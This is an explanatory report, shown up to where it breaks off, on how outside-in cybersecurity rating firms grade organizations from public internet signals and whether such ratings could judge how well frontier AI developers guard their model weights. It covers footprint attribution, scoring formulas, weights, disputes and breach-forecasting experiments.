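# Can outside-in cybersecurity ratings judge the security of AI labs?

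## What security ratings are and why they might be applied to AI labs

An outside-in cybersecurity rating is a grade of an organization's security that a rating company computes from data observable on the public internet, without access to the organization's internal systems. The rater first works out which domains and internet addresses belong to the organization (its footprint). It then collects signals from them, which are single facts such as an expired website certificate or a database port open to the internet, and combines these signals into a number or a letter. The grade is an estimate of the organization's security posture, meaning how well it prevents, detects and contains attacks. Reuters' *US banks, corporations establish principles for cyber risk ratings firms* (2017) compared the ratings to FICO scores, which American lenders use to judge borrowers.

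Suppose a hospital wants to use an outside company's AI to summarize patient letters. If attackers break into the supplier, the patients' data leaks just as if they had broken into the hospital. So before signing, the hospital's security team looks up the supplier's security grade. The purchase goes ahead with routine checks if the grade is good, but if it is poor, the team asks questions, demands repairs or chooses a different supplier. After signing, the team gets an alert if the grade falls.

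AI developers are already on such watch lists. SecurityScorecard's undated public profile, *OpenAI Inc Security Rating*, attributes about 1,000 internet addresses to OpenAI and reports that 656 companies monitor it. SecurityScorecard's *Anthropic Security Rating* lists 3,400 addresses and 69 monitoring companies, and classifies Anthropic under "Retail". That error matters if a buyer compares a supplier with the rest of its industry.

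### How the business arose

Stephen Boyer and Nagarjuna Venna founded Bitsight, the first security rating company, in 2011. In *Celebrating 10 Years of Bitsight*, Boyer recalls the original idea, which was that nobody published independent, continuous measurements of how well organizations protected themselves, so companies, insurers, investors and governments could not take security into account in their decisions. At the time, few companies realized that their suppliers could put them at risk.

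In 2013, attackers breached the American retailer Target through a heating and air-conditioning contractor, taking the personal information of 70 million customers and the data of 40 million payment cards. *Into the Breach*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how a group of start-ups formed around this kind of third-party risk. SecurityScorecard dates from 2013, according to its investor Intel Capital, and Black Kite from 2016, according to a comparison page by its competitor Bitsight. By 2017, RiskRecon and UpGuard were selling ratings, and FICO had entered the market by buying the rating company QuadMetrics.

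The raters graded companies that had not asked for a grade, usually without their knowledge, as the legal news service JD Supra noted in 2017. That June the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, published *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* (2017) with the support of more than 40 companies, including large banks and the raters Bitsight, RiskRecon and SecurityScorecard. Under the principles, any rated organization, whether or not it is a customer, may see and dispute its rating and the data behind changes in it. Raters should also validate their methods and should not publish individual organizations' ratings, so a public ranking of AI developers would go against the industry's own norm.

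Each rating company uses its own scale and keeps its exact formula a trade secret. Bitsight's scale runs from 250 to 900, although Bitsight's *Cyber Security Information* gives 300 to 820 as the range that organizations can currently achieve. SecurityScorecard (2025) grades from A to F, overall and on ten separate factors. UpGuard scores out of 950. Bitsight says it monitors more than 40 million organizations, and SecurityScorecard says it rates more than 12 million companies. The trade journalist Hinton (2026), in *One In Five Companies Look Quantum-Ready From Outside*, puts Black Kite's coverage at about 330,000.

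### Who uses the grades

The main customers for security ratings are still companies checking their suppliers, but some companies also monitor their own rating or look up a firm they plan to acquire.

Insurers were early users of security ratings because they have to tell good risks from bad ones before they price cover against cyberattacks. Bitsight launched its first product for insurers in September 2014, according to its company timeline. Black Kite's research chief told Hinton (2026), in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*, that several insurers use the firm's data in underwriting and that some will not write a policy for a company that scores below a set threshold.

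Credit analysts use the same data. The rating agency Moody's studied Bitsight's observations of more than 9,000 organizations whose debt it rates. It found that software flaws attackers were already known to exploit stayed visible from outside for a median of 87 days, according to DIGIT's *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds* (2026). TechTarget's *AI will drive up credit cost of weak cyberdefenses, says Moody's* (2026) reports that Moody's warned in October 2026 that weak defenses would increasingly raise organizations' borrowing costs. If so, investors have a direct reason to care about this data even if they doubt the scores.

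Regulation adds to the demand. In the United States, a bank regulator's 2013 guidance made banks responsible for their suppliers' performance, including security. An executive at FICO told Communications of the ACM that banks then began to want continuous monitoring instead of periodic reviews. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes further. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses (EUR-Lex summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*). Under the full text, also on EUR-Lex, a financial firm must investigate a technology supplier before signing a contract, and may sign only with suppliers that meet appropriate security standards. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm a right to monitor the supplier on an ongoing basis.

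Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, cite DORA as one reason ratings increasingly matter in practice. The link is loose, because DORA's articles on supplier contracts do not mention ratings and describe the right to monitor as unrestricted access, inspection and audit, not observation from outside. A daily rating can help a bank decide which supplier to inspect first, but it cannot replace the inspection.

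### Three ways to assess an organization

A buyer who wants to know how secure a supplier is can ask it, send someone in to check, or look from outside.

A buyer can ask about a supplier's security by sending a questionnaire, with questions such as whether employees log in with a second factor and how quickly the supplier installs security updates. This mostly takes staff time on both sides, which adds up for a company with hundreds of suppliers. The supplier has to cooperate, and because nobody checks the answers, it also has to be honest and well informed about its own systems. The answers start to go out of date as soon as the buyer receives them.

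The two common ways of sending someone in are audits and penetration tests. In an audit, an independent accountant or assessor examines records and tests whether the organization follows the controls it describes. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break in, with permission, and report how far they got. Both produce much better evidence than a questionnaire because someone other than the supplier does the checking, but they take far more specialist time and require the supplier to grant access. In *Assessing Cyber Risk From External Information*, Rosenzweig (2020) argues that legal, social or political obstacles often block inside access, and that audits are cumbersome, adversarial and hard to scale. He draws a comparison with the American tax authority, which was auditing fewer than 0.6 percent of returns.

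A supplier's customers usually see only a summary of this inside work. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers documents about a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, a standard examination in which an independent auditor tests over a period of months whether a company's controls operate as described. The portal serves ChatGPT customers who want to know that their data is safe, which is a separate matter from how well OpenAI guards its own models. Customers see even less of penetration tests. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary*, labelled "OpenAI" on its compliance site, covers a five-day reporting period in December 2023 and gives the scope of the tests but none of the findings. Withholding the findings is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it means the reader has to take the result on trust.

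Raters scan a company's systems from the outside, so they don't need its cooperation, and the company may never know it was rated. Buyers pay for a subscription to the ratings. Adding another company costs the rater little, so one firm can cover millions of organizations and update their grades daily. Bitsight presents this approach as a replacement for self-reported controls and one-off assessments.

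This saving makes the findings less certain. In November 2026 Black Kite published a scan of 18,160 suppliers of AI products and flagged a critical unpatched flaw at 34.2 percent of them. The scan matched the software versions visible from outside against lists of known flaws, without testing whether an attacker could use those flaws. Black Kite's research chief told Hinton that each flag was "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole", because a supplier can repair a flaw without changing the version number.

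Black Kite did check directly for one flaw, Rapid Reset, which lets attackers knock a website offline. It had flagged 2,902 companies based on version numbers. The check confirmed that 963 were exposed and found the vulnerable feature switched off at 1,059. Intermediary networks blocked the check for the other 880. Fewer than half of the flags Black Kite could check were therefore correct. Rapid Reset may be an unusually bad case, since administrators can turn off the feature it depends on, and Black Kite described no similar test for its other findings. Still, a buyer who treats a flag as a confirmed flaw will often be wrong. Cybercrime Magazine's *Security Ratings Companies* reported one critic's broader opinion that the ratings distort reality and can lead users to misallocate staff and money.

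### Why anyone would want to rate AI labs this way

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts only developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and few others. The most valuable thing such a company owns is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training takes enormous amounts of computing, but the result is a set of files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, free of the developer's monitoring and usage rules. The developer has no way to cancel stolen weights as a bank would cancel a stolen card.

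That makes the weights a natural target for a state-level attacker, such as an intelligence service with a large budget, human agents, knowledge of software flaws that nobody else has found, and the patience to work for years. Such an attacker behaves differently from the criminals whom most buyers of ratings have in mind. Much ordinary cybercrime is opportunistic: the attackers breach whichever organization is easiest and move on from those that are well defended. An intelligence service that wants one company's weights chooses its target before it examines the defenses. RAND, an American research institute, has a scale for the protection of weights that runs from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to stop the most capable states.

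The public mostly has to take AI developers' word for how well they protect their model weights, an arrangement Brundage and colleagues describe as companies "grading their own homework". They write that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how developers build and safeguard their systems, and they count model theft among the risks that outsiders should be able to check. Most third-party assessments, they write, rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When a developer does grant deeper access, it is usually under a private contract, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

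If customers cannot tell a well-protected developer from one that only claims to be, a careful firm pays for its precautions while a careless one makes the same claims for less. An independent grade could help the careful firm win customers. Insurers could also use it to set premiums, and governments could use it to compare developers.

Outside-in ratings are attractive for AI labs for the same reasons they were for the hospital. They need no permission from the developer, they apply one method to every company, and the raters already have pages on these companies. UpGuard's *OpenAI Vendor Risk Report* describes hundreds of checks in five categories, such as email security and network security. Brundage and colleagues doubt that any assessment based on public information can be enough, and they argue for auditors with deep access to confidential material. Their proposal is probably better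 if developers agree to it. But such access is slow to negotiate and expensive, and it costs more when auditors are asked to provide more confidence, so it is worth first finding out how much the cheaper outside-in ratings can do.

Whether security ratings are useful for judging AI labs depends on two questions. The first is whether the scores predict ordinary breaches. Raters say they do, and the claim can be tested because thousands of graded companies have since had security incidents and thousands have not. If companies with low grades are not breached more often than those with high grades, the ratings are of little use to anyone.

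The second question is whether a method that works on ordinary companies would also work on a few firms that states try to hack. Among the AI suppliers in Black Kite's scan with a known headcount, nearly half employed ten people or fewer, so even a rating built on "AI companies" rests mainly on firms quite unlike a frontier developer. Rosenzweig is hopeful about measuring security from outside, but concedes that while it may show how vulnerable an organization is, it leaves out the threat, including who wants to get in and how hard they will try.

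## How a score is computed from public signals

Each step in computing a score, from attributing the footprint to collecting signals and combining them, involves guesses that can change the grade.

### Finding an organization's machines

Every machine that accepts connections from the open internet has an IP address. Scanning that address may reveal an outdated server, but usually not who owns it. The rater therefore has to work out which addresses belong to an organization, known as its footprint, before it can count any findings toward that organization's score.

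*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) describes how Bitsight matched internet addresses to companies by hand. A researcher started from a company's main domain and read public sources to learn its industry and number of employees. The researcher used news reports and financial filings to find the subsidiaries it fully owned. The researcher then looked up the addresses of the company and its subsidiaries in the regional internet registries, which list the holder of each block of addresses, and in routing data, which shows which network announces itself as the destination for a block. A second researcher checked the result independently. By 2015 Bitsight had mapped 1.8 billion addresses, or 42 percent of all addresses in IPv4, the older of the two formats in use. The study covered 36,982 organizations, including the whole Fortune 500.

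Bitsight now monitors far too many organizations to assign two researchers to each. According to Bitsight's *Control and Responsibility for IP Addresses and Domains*, software first matches addresses and domains to organizations using registration and routing records, and researchers then check the matches. A newer system, described in Bitsight's *The Graph of Internet Assets* (2025), also compares certificates, logos and identifiers embedded in web pages. The comparison can reveal a forgotten server whose registry entry doesn't mention the organization it belongs to.

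SecurityScorecard also relies on automation. Sohval (2024), its vice president of data science, explains in *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology* that each data source has a confidence level, and that the software links an address to a domain if the combined confidence is high enough. He concedes that attribution can never be fully accurate. Outside testers checked a random sample of scorecards and found 94 percent accuracy for addresses. If that rate held for SecurityScorecard's profile of Anthropic, about 200 of the 3,400 addresses listed would belong to someone else.

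Cloud hosting causes many of these errors. Registries list rented cloud addresses under the provider's name, so the Internet footprint of the company renting them looks smaller than it is and the provider's looks larger, as Edwards and colleagues point out. Rented addresses also pass from one customer to another, sometimes within hours. A rater with outdated records will blame the previous customer for the new one's security problems. To limit this, SecurityScorecard scans cloud addresses several times a day and the rest of the IPv4 internet every ten days.

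Shared addresses also make faults harder to count and to trace to one company. An office often sends all its traffic through one public address, so ten infected laptops can look like one. On a shared web server, the sites of many unrelated businesses may sit behind a single address. Under Bitsight's *IP Address CIDR Block Mapping Process*, a company gets a block of addresses only if it is the sole or main user. This rule keeps other users' faults off the company's record, but it also leaves out the company's own faults when a rater could trace them only through a shared address.

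### What raters look for

Raters collect signals by sending requests to machines and recording the answers, without trying to break in. They also run sensors around the internet that record traffic, including traffic from infected machines. In a white paper on its method, Bitsight (2026) says it uses more than 100 data sources, some bought from partners.

**Open ports.** A port is a numbered channel on which a machine accepts one kind of connection, such as web pages or database queries. The scanner tries the ports at each address and notes which services answer. Edwards and colleagues used monthly scans of 250 ports and sorted 21 common services by risk. They classed direct database access as risky, along with Telnet, an old remote-login service that sends passwords unencrypted. They classed web servers as neutral, because they have to face the public, and encrypted remote login as reasonable.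 Attackers can target an exposed database directly, and its exposure also suggests that nobody in the company tracks what faces the internet.

**Encryption and certificates.** When a browser opens a secure website, the server presents a certificate confirming its identity, and the two sides agree on a method of encryption. A scanner does the same, saves the certificate and tests which outdated methods the server still accepts. Common faults are expired certificates and keys short enough to break. These faults rarely let an attacker in, but Edwards and colleagues treat them as a sign of how well a company runs its security because they are relatively easy to fix.

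**Mail and domain settings.** Three public records help stop outsiders from forging a company's email. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM provides a key for checking a message's signature, and DMARC specifies how the receiving server should handle mail that fails these checks. If these records are missing, criminals can more easily send invoices or password requests in the company's name, and raters infer that its administrators skip routine precautions.

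**Software and patching.** Many servers include the name and version of their software in their responses. The rater compares the version with public lists of known flaws. It also scans repeatedly to see how long a flawed version stays in place, and infers from this how quickly the company installs security updates. Browsers on employees' computers also send their version and operating system to the websites they visit. Bitsight gets its data on these computers from partners and updates it weekly.

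**Infected machines.** A botnet is a group of infected machines that criminals control remotely. In many botnets, the malware generates a changing list of domain names and contacts them for instructions. Anubis Networks, the security company that supplied this data for Edwards and colleagues, reverse-engineered the malware to predict which names it would generate and registered some of them. Infected machines then contacted Anubis and revealed their IP addresses. Where infected machines passed instructions among themselves, Anubis ran the malware on its own machine and queried the others. In 2015 it monitored 120 botnets and counted over 650 million infection days, each being one infected address on one day. A long infection suggests that the company being rated failed to keep the malware out and then failed to notice it.

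**File sharing.** BitTorrent lets users exchange files directly, using public lists of the addresses that offer each file. Edwards and colleagues collected these lists from two of the largest trackers, the services that keep them, and counted the files offered from each organization's addresses. Pirated films and programs often carry malware. Many security-conscious companies block BitTorrent, so its presence also suggests loose control over what employees install.

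**Leaked credentials.** Raters search published collections of stolen logins for a company's email addresses. A match could mean that an attacker has a working password and doesn't need a software flaw. Bitsight shows these matches to customers but doesn't count them in the rating. Many websites don't check that people own the email addresses they register with, so a match may have nothing to do with the company's employees. Sohval also marks credentials at risk as informational in SecurityScorecard's list of issues, which means they don't affect the score.

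Raters also count publicly reported breaches. When a breach becomes public, SecurityScorecard cuts the company's score by 10 percent, for example from 90 to 81, and the penalty fades to nothing over 30 days.

### From findings to a grade

A large company has more faults than a small one that runs its machines equally well, because it has more machines. Bitsight gives the example of two equally secure companies that merge. The new company has the findings of both but is no less secure. Raters therefore compare each company with others of its size, measured by the number of addresses, employees or total observations.

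SecurityScorecard plots the number of findings of each type against footprint size for all the organizations it rates and fits a curve through the averages. The curve bends, Sohval writes, so simply dividing findings by addresses would distort the scores. The company then gives each type of finding a value, z, that is 0 if there are no findings and 1 if their number equals the average for that size. According to SecurityScorecard's *How Does Scoring Work* (2025), the score for one group of issues comes from multiplying each z by a weight, adding the results, scaling the sum and subtracting it from 100. In general form:

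score = 100 − k × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ)

Here w is the weight of each signal, n is the number of signals, and k sets how many points an average company loses.

In this invented example, Alder has 50 addresses and Birch has 5,000. The rater uses four signals, defines z as the number of findings divided by the average for companies of the same size, and sets k at 20. A company that is average on all four signals therefore scores 80.

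| Signal | Weight | Alder: found / average | Alder: z | Birch: found / average | Birch: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired certificates | 0.1 | 1 / 2 | 0.5 | 60 / 40 | 1.5 |
| Exposed database ports | 0.4 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 | 5 / 10 | 0.5 |
| Outdated server software | 0.3 | 2 / 4 | 0.5 | 80 / 80 | 1 |
| Infected machines | 0.2 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 | 10 / 10 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.20 | | 0.85 |
| Score | | | 96 | | 83 |

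Birch has 155 findings and Alder has three, yet their scores are only 13 points apart. Alder gets an A and Birch a B on SecurityScorecard's scale, where an A is 90 or above and each lower grade down to D covers ten points.

Now suppose the rater relies on an outdated record and attributes one more server to Alder by mistake. Alder rented the server's address last year, but the current tenant runs outdated software with an expired certificate and an open database port. Alder's weighted sum rises to 1.125 and its score falls from well above Birch's to 77.5, a C, which is below Birch's. The database port alone lowers the score by 16 points, because companies of Alder's size have only half a port exposed on average. If the rater attributes the same server to Birch instead, Birch's score drops by about one point and it keeps its B.

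Bitsight studied its own ratings and found that correcting a company's footprint usually leaves the rating unchanged. When the rating does change, it is as likely to rise as to fall. The errors therefore roughly cancel out for an insurer with thousands of policies, but not for a buyer judging one small supplier.

Unlike the formula, Bitsight's method grades organizations relative to one another. For each kind of signal, Bitsight ranks all the organizations it rates and gives the top 10 percent an A and the bottom 20 percent an F. It then computes a weighted sum, stretches the results across its scale so that most companies land toward the top, and rounds down to the nearest ten points. Finally, it adjusts the score for past breaches.

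Ranking companies against each other keeps ratings steady when a new kind of malware infects machines everywhere, but it also means an A shows only that a company does better than nine in ten others. If every company neglected its servers equally, the grades would stay the same. Bitsight says it ranks companies because security is hard to measure in absolute terms, but a buyer worried about a particular attacker needs an absolute measure of whether the defenses are good enough to stop that attacker.

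A botnet infection affects a Bitsight rating for up to 180 days, because the company's data suggest that an infection still indicates weak security months later. An open port, by contrast, stops counting once a new scan confirms that it is closed. If Bitsight temporarily can't collect data for a signal, it can keep using the last grade for up to 400 days, so part of a daily rating may rest on observations more than a year old.

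Companies also differ in which checks apply to them. A check on how well a mail protection is set up, for example, applies only to companies that use that protection. Hanad and colleagues studied 5,188 records from a commercial rating platform and found that low-scoring organizations tended to have fewer applicable checks. Two companies with the same score may therefore have been scored on quite different checks.

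### How raters set the weights

Bitsight publishes its weights. They have applied since an update on July 16, 2026.

| What Bitsight measures | Share of the rating |
|---|---|
| Infected or misused machines | 26% |
| Critical known flaws and how fast the company repairs them | 20% |
| Encryption settings | 15% |
| Certificates | 10% |
| Open ports | 10% |
| Outdated software on servers, computers and phones | 6% |
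| Web application security | 5% |
| Mail records (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) | 3% |
| Devices that contact unintended parties | 2.5% |
| File sharing | 2.5% |

Encryption settings and certificates together count for 25 percent, almost as much as all evidence of infected machines.

Bitsight says it judges findings using breach statistics, official standards and expert advice. In the July update it began to count DMARC, cut the weight of infected machines by one percentage point and changed how it grades slow repairs. It also stopped giving organizations that have no domain of their own, and so can't send email, an F for a missing SPF record and a C for a missing DKIM record. Bitsight data scientists Al Rashid, Hadjinicolaou and Yang (2026) report in *Bitsight's Ratings Algorithm Update for 2026 Makes Risk Vectors More Impactful* that the new ratings correlate with breaches about as well as the old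 ones did. Breach records alone therefore evidently don't determine the method, and some of the choices are matters of judgment.

SecurityScorecard has described a more statistical approach in *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores* (Sohval, 2024). Sohval started with 16,583 publicly reported breaches from 2019 to mid-2023, excluding stolen laptops, theft by employees and accidental disclosures. For comparison, he selected the same number of organizations without a reported breach, matched by footprint size.

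The timing was harder, because companies often discover a breach months after it begins. Sohval took the midpoint of each reported breach period, moved it back 90 days, and averaged the victim's signals over the eight weeks around that date. He measured how strongly each of more than 200 signals correlated with a breach, and signals with stronger correlations count more toward the score. Weak encryption settings ranked highest, which Sohval calls perhaps surprising, and outdated browsers and operating systems also ranked high.

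These weights depend on which breaches become public, so they are tuned to the kinds of attack that companies detect and have to disclose. Sohval estimates that as many as 60 to 89 percent of breaches go unreported, so the comparison group probably includes many companies that were breached. If an intelligence service copied a company's files and left unnoticed, that theft would also be missing from the breach data.

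Outsiders still can't recompute a score. Sohval's list of issues gives each one a level, such as low or high, but not the underlying number. Bitsight publishes percentages but not the exact corrections for size. In *How Does Scoring Work*, SecurityScorecard attributes the severity levels to outside authorities and experts, whereas Sohval derives them from correlations with breaches.

Keeping the formula secret may make the scores harder to game. Hanad and colleagues note that companies could gradually reconstruct the formula if a platform told them exactly how many points each repair would earn. They propose giving companies estimates from a second model that only approximates the real one.

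### Weaknesses and habits

Some signals are direct evidence of a weakness. If a machine contacts a captured botnet domain, malware is almost certainly running on it. If a database accepts queries from any stranger, an attacker can query it too. The rater may still be wrong about which company the machine or database belongs to.

Other signals are proxies that matter mainly for what they suggest about a company's habits. An expired certificate seldom helps an intruder, but it suggests that nobody is responsible for renewing certificates, and a company that forgets those may forget security updates too. Sohval compares this to car insurance, where a speeding ticket doesn't cause a crash but drivers with tickets crash more often. Edwards and colleagues found that certificate faults and file sharing were associated with botnet infections, and they suggest that immature security causes all three.

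A version number is direct evidence of which software a server reports running, but only a proxy for whether a known flaw in that software is still there, as Black Kite's check for Rapid Reset showed.

When a rater weights signals by their correlation with breaches, a proxy can count for more than a real weakness. Sohval's list gives each issue a breach risk, which sets its weight, and a separate threat level. A website whose login cookies lack a standard protective setting has a high breach risk and a low threat level, while a critical known flaw in an exposed service has the reverse. An issue named "Infected by Targeted Attack" is only informational, so it doesn't lower the score. Such findings may be too rare or too new to show a statistical link with breaches, but they matter most to a company that expects spies to target it.

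Proxies also stop working if companies fix only what raters can see. If a company hires someone to renew its certificates because a customer complained, its grade will improve, but its internal security may not. An insurer can tolerate this as long as most companies don't do it. It is a bigger problem when a few companies know that everyone is watching their scores.

### Disputing a score

Because errors are unavoidable, a fair rating needs a way to correct them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's 2017 principles include a right to dispute a rating. Under these principles, the rater should also mark the rating as disputed until the dispute is settled, and promptly update it with any correction the rater accepts.

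A company can appeal a Bitsight finding that is wrong or belongs to someone else. In *Investigating and Appealing Diligence Findings*, Bitsight asks for evidence such as ownership records, scan results or screenshots of internal logs, and allows seven to ten business days for the review. If the finding was correct but the company has since fixed the problem, it can't appeal and has to request a new scan, where possible, or wait for the finding to expire. Infected phones on a guest Wi-Fi network count against the host company, but it can exclude the network for a year at a time by declaring it a guest network.

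SecurityScorecard lets a company dispute a finding on three grounds: the machine belongs to someone else, the company can't reproduce the problem, or it has a compensating control, meaning a protection that makes up for the fault. A backported patch, which repairs an old version of a program without changing its version number, counts as a compensating control. SecurityScorecard warns companies with backported patches not to report the flaw as fixed, because its scanner would find the old version number again and reject the request. They have to describe the patch in writing instead.

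SecurityScorecard raises the scores of companies that submit verified certifications, such as a SOC 2 report, so those scores don't rest on outside observation alone. This probably makes the scores more accurate, since a scan can't detect most of a company's defenses. It also makes them harder to compare, because one company may have submitted its certifications while an equally secure competitor never looked at its profile.

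SecurityScorecard also uses disputes to measure its accuracy. It takes the companies that have filed disputes and divides the number of domains, addresses or findings they reject by the number on their profiles. If ten companies each have 1,000 domains on their profiles and each rejects ten, the rate is 1 percent. This calculation misses errors that nobody reports and machines that the rater never found. A company has a strong reason to contest a faulty server that isn't its own, but little reason to report one of its own that the rater missed. Disputes therefore tend to raise scores, even where the original errors raised and lowered them equally.

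## Forecasting experiments: predicting incidents from outside data

Researchers can test whether outside signals predict breaches by comparing organizations that suffered an incident with organizations that apparently didn't. They collect signals for both groups, train a statistical model on some of the organizations, and check its predictions for the rest against recorded incidents. The researchers build their own models rather than testing commercial ratings, but their models use some of the same signals, and they publish their methods and errors in more detail than the rating companies do.

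### The 2015 experiment

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) tested whether an outsider could forecast an organization's breaches without its cooperation. Later researchers still use the experiment as a benchmark. Two of the team also worked for the rating company QuadMetrics.

The researchers computed 258 features, the model's input numbers, for each organization. Five measure faults in how the organization runs its network. One of these is the share of its website certificates that browsers don't trust. Another is the share of its network addresses with an open resolver, a server that looks up domain names for anyone and that attackers can misuse to flood others with traffic. Another 180 features are daily counts, over 60 days, of the organization's addresses on public blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning. The researchers condensed these counts into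 another 72 features, such as how long the bad periods lasted and how often they came back. The last feature is the organization's size, measured in addresses.

The ground truth came from more than 1,000 incident reports in three public collections. About 700 were from the VERIS Community Database (VCDB), which Verizon's security team maintains, and the rest were from two smaller lists of hacking incidents. The researchers traced each victim's internet addresses by hand. If a victim rented its web server, the researchers sometimes had to use the hosting company's network instead. For example, when hackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, the model received the average condition of everyone on the network of the city's hosting company, Linode. For comparison, the researchers picked organizations at random from the nearly three million listed in the registries of internet addresses.

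Their model was a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether more than a fifth of an organization's certificates are untrusted. An algorithm derives each tree's questions from a random part of the training data. The forest combines the trees' results into a risk score from 0 to 1. The researchers choose a threshold, and the model flags every organization that scores above it.

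The researchers trained the model on roughly the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half, so the test was a real forecast. The data on network faults predated all the incidents, which began in August 2013. The model flagged 90 percent of the later victims (its true positive rate) and 10 percent of the non-victims (its false positive rate). With a stricter threshold, the rates were around 80 and 5 percent. On the VCDB incidents, the results held up when they forecast up to a year ahead instead of one month.

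When the model used all 258 features, the five network faults contributed the most to its predictions, about 32 percent of the total, and untrusted certificates alone contributed 15 percent. But a model that used only the network faults did worse than one that used only the organization's size. Of the groups of features tested alone, the 72 summaries worked best. Among them, the length and frequency of the bad periods mattered about twice as much as the number of blacklisted addresses. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that how quickly an organization cleans up its machines is a better guide to its risk than how many bad machines it has. They also point out that most of the incidents were breaches of web pages, and untrusted certificates are a sign of badly run web servers. Certificates may be a much weaker signal for thefts from internal systems.

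The researchers also checked the model's scores for victims of the best-known breaches of 2013 and 2014. With a threshold of 0.85, the model would have flagged Sony Pictures (0.90), eBay (0.88) and Home Depot (0.85), but missed Target (0.84). They also count JPMorgan Chase as a success, but the score of 0.92 is for Online Tech, a hosting service that the bank used. These examples prove little on their own, because a tenth of the non-victims also scored above the threshold, including Axtel at 0.87, and the model would have missed Home Depot if the threshold had been 0.01 higher.

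### How often a flag is right

Most organizations that such a model flags will not suffer a breach, because breaches are rare. The base rate is the share of organizations that suffer one in a given period. Suppose 10 of 1,000 companies will have a breach in the coming year, and the model works as well on them as it did in 2015.

| | Later victims | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
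| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The model flags nine of the ten future victims, along with 99 of the 990 other companies. Only 9 of the 108 flagged companies, or about 8 percent, are later victims. In general form:

share of flags that are right = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. The stricter threshold raises the share of correct flags to about 14 percent, but the model misses two victims instead of one. If only one company in 1,000 will have a breach, the share falls below 1 percent. Cyentia's *IRIS2020* (2020) puts the incident rate of small and medium-sized businesses below 2 percent. At 2 percent, about 16 percent of the flags would be correct.

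A flagged company is eight times as likely as the average company to have a breach, and an unflagged one is about one-ninth as likely. Those differences are large enough for an insurer to use in setting premiums. But if a hospital treated a flag as a prediction that its supplier would have a breach, it would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. Nobody can do this calculation for theft by states from frontier developers, because nobody knows the base rate.

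Overall accuracy is also a misleading measure when incidents are rare. Liu and colleagues point out that classifying every organization in their data as safe would have been right more than 99 percent of the time but would have identified none of the victims.

### Judging a company by its website

Many small companies rent all their servers and have no internet addresses of their own, so a model like the one from 2015 has almost no data on them. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) uses companies' websites instead. The researchers' software visits a company's home page and a selection of other pages, and identifies the technologies behind them from traces in the code. On the site of the genetic testing company 23andMe, for example, it identified 55 technologies, including nine that track visitors. The researchers turned these findings into 1,013 features, most of which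 record whether a site uses a given product or version.

There were two sets of victims from 2022 and 2023. One contained 817 websites of organizations in VCDB that had suffered hacking, malware or social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The other contained 931 websites of ransomware victims. The non-victims were 3,971 sites from a list of the million most popular websites.

The researchers report the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen victim as riskier than a randomly chosen non-victim. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent. Like the true and false positive rates, the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so even a model with a high AUC can flag mostly non-victims when victims are rare.

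| Trained on | AUC on general incidents (VCDB) | AUC on ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| General incidents (VCDB) | 92.3% | 79.3% |
| Ransomware | 84.9% | 86.7% |

Each model did clearly worse on the kind of incident it hadn't been trained on. On general incidents, the chance of ranking a victim below a non-victim was 8 percent for the model trained on them and 15 percent for the model trained on ransomware. On ransomware, it was 13 percent for the ransomware model and 21 percent for the general model. Changes in the attacks over time don't explain the gap, because the ransomware model did as well as before when the researchers tested it on 391 victims from the first seven months of 2024. The general model again did poorly on these victims, with an AUC of 78.6 percent.

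This loss matters for AI labs because it appeared even between general incidents and ransomware, which are fairly similar. Both consist largely of ordinary cybercrime, and both kinds of attacker can exploit many of the same weaknesses. Espionage against a chosen company differs more from both than they do from each other, so the loss would probably be larger for espionage, although the experiment didn't measure it.

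The software visited the websites after the incidents, which weakens the experiment because a company may well change its website after an attack, for instance by buying a protection service. For this reason Sarabi and colleagues avoid the word "forecast". They also repeated the experiment using the last copy of each page saved before the incident in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. The AUC fell for every type of incident, most of all for ransomware.

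The researchers attribute the weak results to the archive, whose copies lack many of the scripts their software uses to recognize technologies, leaving only 590 features. To check this explanation, they trained models on the recent visits with the same reduced set of features, and the results were almost as weak. Hindsight therefore probably does not account for most of the original performance. The researchers cannot test this properly until they have collected website data for long enough before new incidents occur.

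### Victims that are easy to recognize

A more serious problem is the choice of non-victims. In both experiments the victims came from incident databases, but the non-victims came from address registries in the 2015 experiment and a list of popular websites in the 2025 one. Organizations in incident databases tend to be larger and are more often in sectors and countries with strict reporting rules. A model can therefore score well by recognizing the type of organization that ends up in a database, regardless of its security. Sarabi and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing Woods and Böhme's *SoK* (2021). They tried to reduce it by leaving out websites without a privacy policy, since many of those belong to individuals.

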